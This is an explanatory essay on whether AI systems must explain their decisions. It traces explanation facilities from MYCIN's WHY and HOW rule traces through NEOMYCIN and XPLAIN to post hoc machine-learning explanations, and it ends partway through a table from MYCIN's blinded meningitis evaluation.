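# When an AI system must explain its decisions, and when accuracy is enough

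## What an explanation facility is, and what the dispute is about

An expert system is a computer program that gives specialist advice by applying knowledge from human experts, usually in the form of if-then rules. Research groups built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s for work such as deducing the structure of molecules, diagnosing disease and choosing drugs. An explanation facility is the part of such a program that answers questions about why the program asked for a piece of information or how it reached a conclusion.

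People have disagreed since the 1970s about whether an AI system needs an explanation facility. Some hold that it is enough for a system's decisions to be as good as a human expert's, and that an explanation is optional. Others hold that nobody should act on advice they cannot question, however good the adviser's record. The argument began over rule-based medical programs and now also concerns machine learning, where the most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain.

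### A consultation with MYCIN

A group at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on serious infections and the drugs to treat them. The physician sat at a terminal and answered about fifty questions on the patient and the laboratory results. MYCIN then listed the organisms it had identified as likely causes and recommended a drug and dose.

MYCIN's medical knowledge was stored in rules, which grew to about 500, according to van Melle in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. One rule is roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to live only without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the conclusion holds when the conditions are met, on a scale from −1 to 1. MYCIN worked backwards from its goal.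 To identify an organism, it retrieved the rules for determining identity, then tried to establish each rule's conditions, first from other rules and, where those failed, by asking the physician. It therefore asked almost every question in order to apply a particular rule, and to explain the question, the explanation facility only had to display that rule.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, which is that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If it is also true that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the reply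 continues, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The reply ends with the number of the rule the program is using, 037.

When the physician asks WHY a second time, MYCIN goes one step further up its chain of reasoning and replies that it needs the category because Rule 003 uses it to identify the organism. HOW goes down the chain. When the physician asks how the program established the point about oxygen, it cites Rule 027 and the strengths that rule gave to two alternatives. When the physician asks the same about the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question where the physician entered it. A physician who had misread the laboratory slip when answering that question could find the mistake here.

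These replies are rule traces, which repeat the rules the program is applying. They do not give the physician the reason an infection caught outside hospital points to that family of bacteria. Giving that reason would require a deeper kind of explanation, called a justification, and MYCIN's rules mostly lacked the knowledge needed for one.

### Whom MYCIN's explanations were for

Accounts differ on who the builders intended to read these replies. Simon Brooke writes in *History*, a chapter on how expert-system explanation developed, that MYCIN itself had no explanation facility. He says a separate program called TEIRESIAS supplied one as a debugging aid for knowledge engineers (the programmers who turn an expert's knowledge into rules), and that the project did not expect physicians to use or need it.

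The builders' own chapters contradict him on the main point. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* lists seven prerequisites for the acceptance of a clinical consultation program, from a paper the team published in 1974, in the project's first years. The fourth and fifth are about what doctors need. The fourth is that the program explain its advice, giving enough of its reasoning for the user to decide whether to follow the recommendation. The fifth is that a physician be able to ask for the justification of a specific inference.

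Brooke is partly right. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's builders, describes the first version as a programmer's tool. Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP to help him debug the system. At their weekly research meetings, the group saw that the same rule in English would be useful to a physician, and they devised a way to translate it. The first journal article on MYCIN, in 1973, already included examples. Randall Davis, who wrote TEIRESIAS, later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW.

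The same retrospective warns against treating explanation as the primary focus of the original conception, and says that the moment when the idea first came up could not be recalled. This account is more measured, and probably more reliable, than the later recollection of Clancey (2019), a member of the team, that expert-systems projects of the 1970s treated explanation as "an obvious design requirement". But the team did put work into explanation. The part of MYCIN that chose drugs was at first ordinary program code, not rules, so the system could not explain a choice of drug as it explained a diagnosis. Clancey rewrote that part so that the system could explain both.

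### Black boxes, and explanations made afterwards

MYCIN could answer WHY because the rules that produced its advice were also readable statements about medicine. Many later systems contain no such rules. In a black-box system, people can observe the outputs but cannot follow how the system produced them.

A neural network can screen photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Its developers collect many photographs that doctors have graded, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs closely match the grades. The network can then estimate the probability of disease from a new photograph. The developers can see every weight, but an ophthalmologist who read them all would still not learn why the network gave a particular photograph a probability of 0.9.

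A post hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards. For the retinal network, a second program might blank out one small patch of the photograph at a time, run the network again and record how far the probability falls. Colouring each patch by the size of the fall gives the doctor a heat map, perhaps with a bright spot over what looks like a small haemorrhage. The map locates something that affected the output, but it doesn't show what the network computed from that spot. It can also miss influences, for instance when two patches carry the same information and blanking out either one alone changes nothing. MYCIN displayed Rule 037 because it was applying that rule, whereas the heat map is an inference from outside the network and may not match how the network reached its decision.

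### Transparency as part of the definition

One way to settle whether an expert system needs an explanation facility is to define "expert system" so that it requires one. *Research on Expert Systems* (Buchanan, 1981) came close to this. Bruce Buchanan, who worked on MYCIN and the earlier chemistry program DENDRAL, distinguished expert systems from other AI programs by their utility, performance and transparency. Utility, which he thought the least important, meant that the program worked on a problem somebody needed solved. High performance was the hallmark. Transparency meant that people familiar with the problem could understand the program, though it did not have to reason as a human expert does. He added transparency to separate AI programs from very good numerical algorithms. He granted that statistical pattern recognition performed well on many important problems, but thought a user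 would learn little from a replay of its algebra.

Others went further. Dobbs and Saunders (1990), in *Explanation Generation in Expert Systems*, report Firebaugh's view that the explanation facility is what distinguishes an expert system from other knowledge-based programs, so a program without one is not an expert system.

The early history does not fit that definition. Brooke points out that two famous early expert systems, INTERNIST and MACSYMA, had nothing approaching an explanation system and were not presented as having one. DENDRAL had an EXPLAIN command, but it only printed the state of some internal variables at the end of a run. MACSYMA, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did symbolic mathematics, and Buchanan himself lists it among the programs that had found serious users. Its users could perhaps do without explanations, since a mathematician who doubts an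 integral can check it by differentiating the result.

A physician has no such quick check on a diagnosis, so INTERNIST is a more telling case. The program, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered more than 500 diseases across internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports a test on 19 difficult published cases containing 43 major diagnoses. The program got 25 of them right, counting tentative answers. The clinicians who had treated the patients got 28, and the specialists who had discussed the cases for publication got 35. So a program without an explanation facility could come close to hospital doctors on hard cases. Its builders still judged it not reliable enough for clinical use, and they listed the ability to explain its "thinking" among the things it needed first.

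These systems show that people could build useful, capable programs without explanation facilities. Whether anyone should rely on such a program is a separate question that no definition will settle.

### The two positions

Those who treat explanation as optional argue that people consult an expert to make the right decision. Anyone can test whether a system helps them do so by comparing its decisions with known outcomes, or with specialists' judgement, over many cases. MYCIN passed such a test, in which outside specialists rated its treatment recommendations as highly as those of Stanford's own experts. If a system has passed, an explanation does not make its advice more correct. And if designers must choose a simpler, less accurate system to get explanations, some patients will get the wrong diagnosis as a result.

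Within the expert-systems community this was a rare opinion. Dobbs and Saunders doubted that anyone working in the field would argue against the need for explanation facilities. The opinion gained ground later in medicine, once machine learning seemed to force a choice between accuracy and intelligibility. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022), which argues against the opinion, describes how the impressive performance of black-box systems first led to a demand for explainable AI. Several authors then replied that a preference for explainable systems could reduce accuracy and amount to a "lethal prejudice".

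William Swartout of MIT gave the opposing case its fullest early statement in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*. He wrote that expert programs rely on rules of thumb, which work well in most cases but may fail in unusual ones. A physician who is suspicious of the advice should therefore be able to ask for the method and the reasons behind it. Expert systems are also narrow, and an explanation can help a user notice that a problem lies outside a system's range. When doctors consult each other, they discuss the case, and the physician asks whether the consultant considered a particular factor or how much weight a finding carried. Swartout expected most physicians to reject a program that offered only a verdict.

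Buchanan added that users will in many cases be responsible for what they do on the program's advice, so they need to understand its rational basis. Dobbs and Saunders quote the most uncompromising version of the case for explanation, from a writer named Forsyth, who feared a run of disasters like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Forsyth considered a reasoning method that nobody can explain to a person unsatisfactory "even if it performs better than a human expert".

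Swartout conceded that a program can perform well without containing the knowledge that justifies it, just as a cook can bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. He and the defenders of accuracy could agree on that and still disagree about explanation, because they have different situations in mind. A test result describes a system's record over many cases, whereas the physician has one patient, who may be the exception. In one case from INTERNIST's evaluation, the program attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disorder that follows from liver failure. Low potassium in fact helps to bring on that disorder, and because of the mistake the program never looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. A bare diagnosis would hide the mistake, but a statement of which finding the program had attributed to which disease would expose it to an attentive reader who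 knew the physiology.

A defender of accuracy can reply that the same physician, looking at the same explanations, will sometimes reject correct advice. If that happens more often than the physician rejects wrong advice, patients are worse off. Experiments can investigate which happens more often.

### Four jobs for an explanation

Much of the dispute comes from asking whether explanation is necessary without saying for what. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives several purposes: an explanation makes experts and others more likely to accept the program, lets non-experts learn from it, lets an expert check its reasoning, and helps its builders debug it. The later Stanford retrospective lists understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion, and notes that they overlap. We can set teaching aside here, because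 a system can be fit to give advice without being fit to teach. The remaining purposes reduce to three jobs. The table adds a fourth, which is missing from both lists. Both sources discuss physicians, experts and system builders, but neither treats the patient as someone with a claim to an explanation.

| Job | Who uses the explanation | What success looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors in a case | The person about to act on the advice | They follow the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong (appropriate reliance) |
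| Repairing the system | Developers, and the experts who supply its knowledge | They find the faulty rule, data or assumption and correct it |
| Winning acceptance | Prospective users and their managers | They take the system into use |
| Giving affected people reasons | The patient, applicant or claimant | They can understand the decision, challenge it and have it corrected (contestability) |

An explanation can do one of these jobs and fail at the rest. Shortliffe's original RULE command helped him debug MYCIN but would have meant nothing to a doctor who did not read LISP. A bank's full and truthful account of why it refused a loan might give the borrower good grounds for an appeal but come too late for the loan officer to use it to spot a mistake.

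Explanations that increase users' acceptance of a system can make them less likely to catch its errors. According to the Stanford retrospective, users who see how the system reaches its conclusions on a few test cases, and find the process reasonable, become more likely to trust it on new ones. That trust extends to new cases in which the system is wrong. A fluent explanation of bad advice may then lead to over-reliance, which means following a system when it is mistaken, and a survey of satisfied users would not reveal the problem.

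Methods other than explanation can also serve most of these purposes. Developers also find faults by testing, and a long record of good results may win over a sceptical hospital without any explanation. But it is hard for a person to contest a decision when nobody has disclosed the grounds for it.

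## How systems produce explanations, and how deep these go

An explanation facility can disclose only a record of what the program did and whatever its builders wrote down about why it should do so. MYCIN's builders supplied the record but left out most of the reasons. Later programs included more of them, and a single MYCIN rule can show what each addition made possible.

Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, calls rule 543 the steroids rule. It applies when the infection is meningitis, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids (the anti-inflammatory drugs that doctors usually call steroids). There is then evidence that the cause is *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

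### The rule trace

In Clancey's sample consultation, MYCIN's question 23 is whether the patient, J. Smith, is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times. The first reply is that if Smith is not a compromised host, then Smith is definitely (1.0) not immunosuppressed. The second is that if Smith is not immunosuppressed, then Smith has definitely not received corticosteroids. The third gives the steroids rule, listing its first three conditions as established and the fourth as still open. The doctor then answers NO to question 23, and MYCIN drops the steroids rule without asking about steroids.

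After the consultation, the doctor can ask whether the program considered steroids. The program replies that it had already found the rule's fourth condition to be false. If the doctor asks how, it cites Rule 395, which links immunosuppression to steroids, and lists question 23 as the last one before it reached that conclusion.

*Explanation* (1980), a chapter on Randall Davis's program TEIRESIAS, describes how to build these commands. The builder picks the smallest action worth explaining, which for MYCIN is the use of one rule, and adds code that records every such action. The builder then chooses a framework in which the record will make sense to a user. For MYCIN, this was the program's own tree of goals and subgoals. Finally, the builder writes a program that presents the record in terms of that tree.

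TEIRESIAS also had to interpret the rules to separate the conditions that already held from those still open. Scott and colleagues compared two ways to make this possible. The builders could store a description with every rule, or write all the rules in a small standard vocabulary and describe only the vocabulary. With a vocabulary, a rule that an expert adds later needs no description of its own.

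Davis put accuracy ahead of comprehensibility, and had to resist the desire to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive. A rule trace is therefore a faithful report, but whether it explains anything depends on what the program does. A chess program that reports only that it "picked the best choice" has explained very little, while a list of its machine operations would obscure the game with detail. Programs that mainly calculate are even harder to explain. Replaying the arithmetic for an electrical network would teach a reader little physics. Davis found it hard to imagine how a program that diagnoses by computing probabilities with Bayes' theorem could be explained, at any level of detail, in a way an ordinary physician could follow.

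### Leaving out steps

Even a readable trace can contain too much. One MYCIN rule is that an organism which is gram-positive and a rod definitely belongs to the category of gram-positive rods, and few doctors want to read that. TEIRESIAS could skip such steps because it had a rough measure of how much each one told the user:

information in a step = −log(certainty factor)

A definite step has a certainty factor of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so it adds no distance. Less certain steps add more. The facility sets the total distance from the current question to the program's top goal at 10, and a number typed after WHY sets how much of that distance one answer covers. In the chapter's example, WHY 4 compresses three rules, with strengths of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.9, into a single reply that the program needs to establish whether the organism was present in significant numbers to determine which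 organisms the treatment should cover. If that is too terse, the user can type EXPLAIN to get every step, or EXPLAIN 2 to get steps about half as large.

The same measure can leave out steps that the program treats as certain but the user doesn't know about, as in J. Smith's case. The two definite steps score 0, and the steroids rule scores about 0.92 for *E. coli* (in natural logarithms). A numbered WHY would therefore skip the first two, and the doctor would read only that the program is asking about a compromised host to identify the organism. If the doctor had forgotten that Smith takes steroid tablets and was about to answer NO, the skipped steps would have shown that MYCIN would take this answer as proof that Smith takes none.

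Davis knew that the measure was crude. Certainty factors are not probabilities, so the logarithm has no formal justification, and a rule gets the same score whether or not the user has seen it before. He valued the measure as an adjustable setting, where relative changes mattered more than the absolute value. According to Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, users seldom used the feature because they had to add the number themselves.

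### Fitting the explanation to the reader

Wallis and Shortliffe wanted the system to make that choice, so they built a prototype that took account of what the user knew. It stored its knowledge as a network of causes. Whoever built the network rated each concept for complexity and importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10.

The program explained a chain of causes by selecting the concepts whose complexity lay between the user's expertise and a ceiling, normally two points higher. Anything below that range was probably obvious to the user, and anything above it too technical. Regardless of complexity, the program always mentioned the ends of the chain and any concept whose importance was at least two points above the user's expertise.

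Their example is how an overactive parathyroid gland (hyperparathyroidism) causes kidney stones. A user with expertise 3 reads that the gland raises blood calcium, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program raises the ceiling by two points and adds that the calcium comes from the breakdown of bone and passes into the urine. A user with expertise 6 also learns which cells break the bone down. High blood calcium is too simple to fall within this user's range, but the program still mentions it because its importance rating of 8 triggers the exception. The explanation doesn't include cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule inside cells, until expertise 7.

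A single rating describes a person's knowledge only roughly, since a kidney specialist may know little about infection. Wallis and Shortliffe suggested separate ratings for different areas, which the program would update as the conversation showed what the user knew, but they did not concentrate on this in the prototype. Their method also needs intermediate concepts that the program can show to a student and leave out for a specialist. MYCIN's steroids rule has none, since it goes directly from the drug to the bacteria.

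### Why the program asks in that order

A doctor may wonder why MYCIN establishes that Smith has meningitis before it tests whether the meningitis is bacterial. Asking WHY repeatedly won't reveal the reason, which Clancey found in the order of the rule's conditions. MYCIN tests conditions from first to last, and about 40 rules resembling the steroids rule have meningitis as their first condition and bacterial meningitis as their third, so the program settles the general diagnosis before the specific one. That order is sensible, but nobody had written the principle behind it anywhere in the program, and the trace presents all four conditions as the same kind of evidence.

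Other conditions in MYCIN's rules have nothing to do with evidence. Rule 535, on alcoholism, applies only to patients over 17. This condition keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, on the assumption that children are not. Age does not affect which bacteria alcoholism lets in. The order in which MYCIN tries its rules is also partly arbitrary. It tries the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it considers alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543).

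MYCIN's rules combined three kinds of knowledge that Clancey proposed storing separately: strategy, structure and support. Strategy is the plan for tackling a problem, such as looking for factors that widen the range of possible diagnoses. Structure is the classification that lets a system apply the plan to medicine. For example, steroid treatment is one of the things that make a patient a compromised host, and bacterial meningitis in a compromised host may have an unusual cause. Support is the reason an inference holds.

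William Clancey and his colleagues reworked MYCIN into a new program, NEOMYCIN, which keeps its strategy in separate rules, called metarules, that don't mention any disease. Under one metarule, the program pursues any unusual causes of a hypothesis. For bacterial meningitis, these include the gram-negative rods, the group that includes *E. coli*. NEOMYCIN then asks whether the patient is a compromised host before asking about particular signs of weakened defences, because its strategy is to ask general questions before specific ones.

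*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes how the program NEOMYCIN explains itself. Each time NEOMYCIN starts a task, such as testing a hypothesis, it records what the task is about and which metarule started it. When the user types WHY, it gives the task and the circumstance that triggered the metarule. For example, if the user types WHY when asked whether a patient named Mary has a fever, NEOMYCIN replies that it is trying to decide whether she has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. A command called ABSTRACT removes Mary's details and leaves the general principle. NEOMYCIN also changes its wording to suit the user, telling a builder of the program that a finding "triggers" a hypothesis but telling a physician that it "is strongly associated with" one.

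For question 23, a strategic explanation could be that the program is looking for unusual causes of bacterial meningitis and is starting with a general question. A doctor who thought the common causes deserved more attention first could object to that plan, but MYCIN's trace shows no plan. In trials, Hasling and colleagues found that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate a strategic explanation. NEOMYCIN also could not justify its metarules or explain why some came before others.

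### Why the rule is sound

None of this explains why steroids should point to *E. coli*. Steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body, including *E. coli*.

Many rules need no such account. Clancey sorted MYCIN's rules by what makes them true. Some rest on a definition, on the identifying properties of an organism, or on a fact about the world, such as that male patients are not pregnant. A program can justify these just by saying which kind they are. A rule that rests on cause and effect requires a mechanism, and it is hard to decide how much of the mechanism to explain. For example, MYCIN had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. Explaining how it binds soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds.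 Clancey thought an explanation could stop when it reaches something the reader already accepts, such as that black teeth are undesirable.

A justification is useful because it shows when to break the rule. A doctor who knows that the tetracycline rule exists to prevent discoloured teeth may prescribe the drug anyway if the infection could kill the child. The steroids rule can fail in a similar way. A patient who uses a mild steroid cream on a patch of eczema is receiving corticosteroids, but the cream hardly affects the immune response. Someone who has read only the rule cannot tell this patient from one on high-dose tablets.

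Clancey wrote a small program that justified MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis by fitting them to a standard story in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program prints that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient a compromised host. The reader has to know that the blood then carries the organisms from the lungs to the lining of the brain. Most rules supply evidence for only one step of the story, and the rest of the story is background knowledge.

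### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

Swartout wanted the computer itself to store the justifications. In the spring of 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program for setting doses of the heart drug digitalis, and to put their questions to him aloud. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout answered that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could not have given this reason. It could describe its check on calcium, for example, only as a procedure that set a reduction factor to 0.75 if the level in the blood was above 10 or the patient was getting calcium through a drip.

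The programmers had known why calcium mattered but had not put the reason in the code. Swartout therefore built XPLAIN, a system in which a program writes the advisor's code and records the reasoning behind it. That program draws on a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model is a network of causes and effects. It includes the fact that high calcium, low potassium and too much digitalis all make parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of rhythm. The domain principles are general methods of treatment. One is that a patient should get less of the drug if they have a finding that causes the same danger as the drug.

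The writing program starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate poisoning by the drug. It looks up the principle for that goal and searches the domain model for everything that fits the pattern. High calcium and low potassium both fit, so the program writes a dose-reducing step for each. It continues until it reaches operations too simple to break down, and it saves the whole tree of goals.

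When the doctor types WHY at the request for a potassium value, XPLAIN finds the current step in the saved tree and uses it to build an answer. It first gives the goal, anticipating digitalis poisoning. It then gives the causal facts that matched the principle: low potassium and digitalis may each lead to ventricular fibrillation by making the heart more prone to fire from the wrong place. Finally, it gives the resulting action, a lower dose. If the doctor then asks the same about calcium, the answer is shorter and notes the parallel with potassium, because the program keeps track of what it has already explained. XPLAIN also leaves out steps that are only record-keeping. The old advisor reported those in full, which probably confused its users.

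If MYCIN were rebuilt on this plan, the writing program would derive the steroids rule from a domain model and a principle. The domain model would link steroids to a weakened immune response, and a weakened response to infection by the body's own bacteria. The principle would direct MYCIN to suspect any organisms that a patient's condition allows to cause infection. The derivation would be the justification for the rule.

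The derivation would not yield the 0.4 for *E. coli*. Clancey notes that the certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally mix an estimate of probability with a judgement of costs and benefits, and a network of causes contains neither. Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype partly addressed this for rules that reason from an effect back to its cause. When asked why raised bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down, it described the mechanism and then listed other possible causes, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury. The list explains why the inference is uncertain, but not the exact degree of uncertainty.

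A justification also differs from a trace in that it need not describe how the program reached its decision. The digitalis program does not consult the causal network when it runs. XPLAIN's account is accurate because XPLAIN derived the program's code from the network and saved the steps. MYCIN's rules were not derived this way. Clancey found that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or did so slowly and tentatively, and he concluded that they had not been thinking through the justifications when they used the rules. A justification written later for the steroids rule can give good grounds for it, but it does not describe how the expert, or MYCIN, arrived at a diagnosis.

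### What depth costs

A rule trace takes little work if the builders plan for it. They need code that logs each rule, a standard vocabulary, and some special code for behaviour outside the goal tree, such as the routine questions at the start of a consultation. Filtering by certainty uses numbers that the rules already contain. Wallis and Shortliffe's method requires two ratings for every concept and one for every rule.

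Strategic explanation took much more work. By 1983 NEOMYCIN had 30 tasks and 74 metarules, and Clancey reports that its builders spent many hours with MYCIN's original developers working out what the parts of MYCIN's rules were for. They also had to separate strategy completely from medical knowledge, because the program could not properly explain any decision that ordinary code still made. Hasling and colleagues therefore rewrote two of its basic functions as tasks and metarules.

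XPLAIN needed a causal model of the subject, a set of principles and a program that could write programs. Swartout rebuilt major parts of the digitalis advisor this way, but not all of it. To cover another field of medicine, he would have needed a new model and new principles, but could have kept the program that wrote programs.

This work is hard to postpone because the missing knowledge is only in the builders' heads while they are building the system. The program runs just as well without it, so nobody notices the loss until someone asks a question. By then the builders may have left or forgotten. *Explanation* warns that nobody yet knew how to add even a trace facility to an existing program, and that designers had to allow for one from an early stage.

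Few developers built more than the trace. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) found that many commercial shells, the general-purpose packages to which customers added their own rules, offered little beyond HOW and WHY, partly because a product meant for every subject had no way to store the extra knowledge. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) judged that most expert systems of the time gave even worse explanations than MYCIN had.

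Lacave and Díez describe REX, a prototype by Wick and Thompson that treats explaining as a separate task from reasoning. The expert system passes REX some clues about how it reached its result, and REX uses these and its own knowledge of the subject to compose an explanation. The explanation may include arguments that played no part in the reasoning. People also do this when they describe how they solved a problem, and the result can be clearer than a replay of the steps. But unlike a trace, the explanation is not guaranteed to match the system's actual reasoning. Swartout had raised a similar objection to explanations that programmers write in advance and store as text, because someone can change the code without updating the text.

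### What current systems offer

Most methods for explaining machine-learning models are post hoc, and so make the same bargain as REX.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model estimates the probability that a gram-negative rod is causing a patient's meningitis. The estimate is 0.10 for a patient with neither steroid treatment nor a low white-cell count, 0.30 for a patient with only one of these, and 0.40 for a patient with both. The hospital adds a second antibiotic when the estimate exceeds 0.35. The table shows what a doctor might read about a patient with both. Its third row assumes that the hospital uses a simple points score instead of the model.

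| Method | What the doctor reads | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-importance scores | Steroids +0.15, low white-cell count +0.15 | A summary of the model's outputs, often an estimate |
| Counterfactual | Without steroids, the estimate would be 0.30 and there would be no second antibiotic | One other output of the model, exactly |
| A model simple enough to read | Steroids 2 points, low white-cell count 2 points, threshold 4 | The computation itself |
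| Reasons written by a language model | Steroids weaken the immune response, so cover gram-negative rods as well | Part of the computation at most |

The importance scores in the table are Shapley values, a widely used type of importance score. To find the score for steroids, the method adds the two findings in each possible order and averages the effect of adding steroids. If steroids come first, the estimate rises by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30. If they come second, it rises by 0.10, from 0.30 to 0.40. The average is 0.15. Suppose a second model gives 0.25 for either finding alone and otherwise produces the same estimates as the first. Both findings still score 0.15. Yet for the same patient without steroids, the first model's estimate is 0.30 and the second's is 0.25. The scores are correct for both models but do not show how either model combines the findings.

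The calculation is exact with two findings, but twenty findings have over a million combinations, so for most kinds of model the software tries only a sample of them. An analyst must also choose a value to replace a missing finding, and different choices give different scores. Other methods, such as LIME, make many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, record the model's output for each, and fit a simple formula to those outputs. The doctor sees the formula's weights. The formula approximates the model for similar patients but may be badly wrong for others.

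A counterfactual is exact, and anyone with access to the model can check it by changing the input and running it again. But several counterfactuals are usually true at once. For this patient, a normal white-cell count would also have brought the estimate down to 0.30, and whoever designed the method decided which of the two the doctor sees. A counterfactual also describes the model rather than the patient, so stopping the steroids would lower the estimate at once but would not remove the bacteria.

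A points score, a short decision tree or a brief list of rules needs no separate explanation, because the doctor can repeat the whole calculation. These are the closest modern equivalents of MYCIN's rule trace and have the same limits. The points come from patterns in past cases, and the score doesn't show why steroids add two. The steroids may have done the harm, or doctors may have given them to patients who were already very ill. Models also become harder to read as they grow. Each of MYCIN's rules was easy to read, but Clancey had to draw diagrams to work out the strategy in several hundred of them. A simple model trained to imitate a black box, however readable, gives only an approximate explanation, because the black box still makes the decisions.

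Language models, which generate text one piece at a time, can write reasons either after an answer or before it. If the model answers first and the doctor then asks why, it composes the reasons from the conversation so far, much as REX built an account after the event. If it writes out its working first, that text becomes part of the input from which it computes the answer. But every word also depends on a very large calculation, which may use information that the text never mentions.

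A language model can readily give the medical reason that MYCIN lacked, which is that steroids impair the immune response and leave the patient open to infection by the body's own bacteria. This reason is medically correct, and a doctor can check it against a textbook, but that check won't show whether the model relied on it to reach its answer. MYCIN's trace was an exact record of its reasoning but gave no medical reason. XPLAIN provided both an exact trace and the medical reason, but only for one drug and after a great deal of work.

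Developers can still get an exact trace of some of what these systems do. If a language model uses an ordinary program to calculate a dose, a log of the exchange will contain the inputs and the result. A doctor who sees that the input "no steroids" is wrong can correct it, as J. Smith's doctor could have by following MYCIN's replies back to question 23.

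## What it means to match human experts

Those who think accuracy is enough would let a doctor act on a system's unexplained advice if the system matches human experts, meaning that it is right as often as the experts on a stated set of cases. A system can meet that condition and still give different answers from an expert for a large share of patients.

### Equal accuracy without agreement

Suppose an expert and a system answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient needs an operation, and each is wrong 100 times. Both are 90% accurate. When both are wrong about a patient, they give the same wrong answer, so they disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong:

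disagreements = 100 + 100 − 2 × (shared errors)

| Errors they share | Cases in which they disagree | Of these, system right | Of these, expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If an expert is wrong about 10% of all patients, chance alone would make the expert wrong about ten of the 100 patients the system gets wrong. The real overlap is probably larger, since some cases are hard for everyone.

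Suppose an expert and a system each make 100 errors. If they share none of them, a hospital that replaces the expert with the system will harm as many patients as before, but different ones. A doctor who consults the system instead has no reason, based on their equal records, to prefer either answer when they disagree. Always following the system leads to 100 errors, and so does always ignoring it. If they share only ten errors, a doctor who could always tell which answer was right would make just those ten. An explanation, or any other help in choosing between the answers, could therefore prevent at most 90 errors. The hospital could also send the 180 disputed cases to a second expert, without using explanations.

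Close agreement with an expert does not prove equal accuracy. Suppose an expert gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a system disagrees with the expert on 50 cases. The system may have corrected 50 of the expert's errors or added 50 of its own, so it makes between 50 and 150 errors. A test that treats the expert's answers as correct would score the system at 95% either way.

### MYCIN's blinded test

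MYCIN's builders knew that expert opinion was an imperfect standard but thought the alternatives were worse. A patient may die despite the right drug or recover despite the wrong one, and the laboratory may grow an organism that nobody could have expected. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter from the project, they therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong.

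In two early studies of blood infections, experts approved about 75% of MYCIN's advice. Its developers had wanted 90% before releasing the program for clinical use. But nobody knew what score a human specialist would have received, and the judges knew they were rating a computer. One objected that it had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a third study, designed to address both problems. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infection. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed drugs from the same written summaries, which ended where treatment began. The tenth prescription for each case was the one the patient's own doctors had given. Eight specialists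 from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a program. The prescriptions were presented in random order and in a standard format.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
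| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

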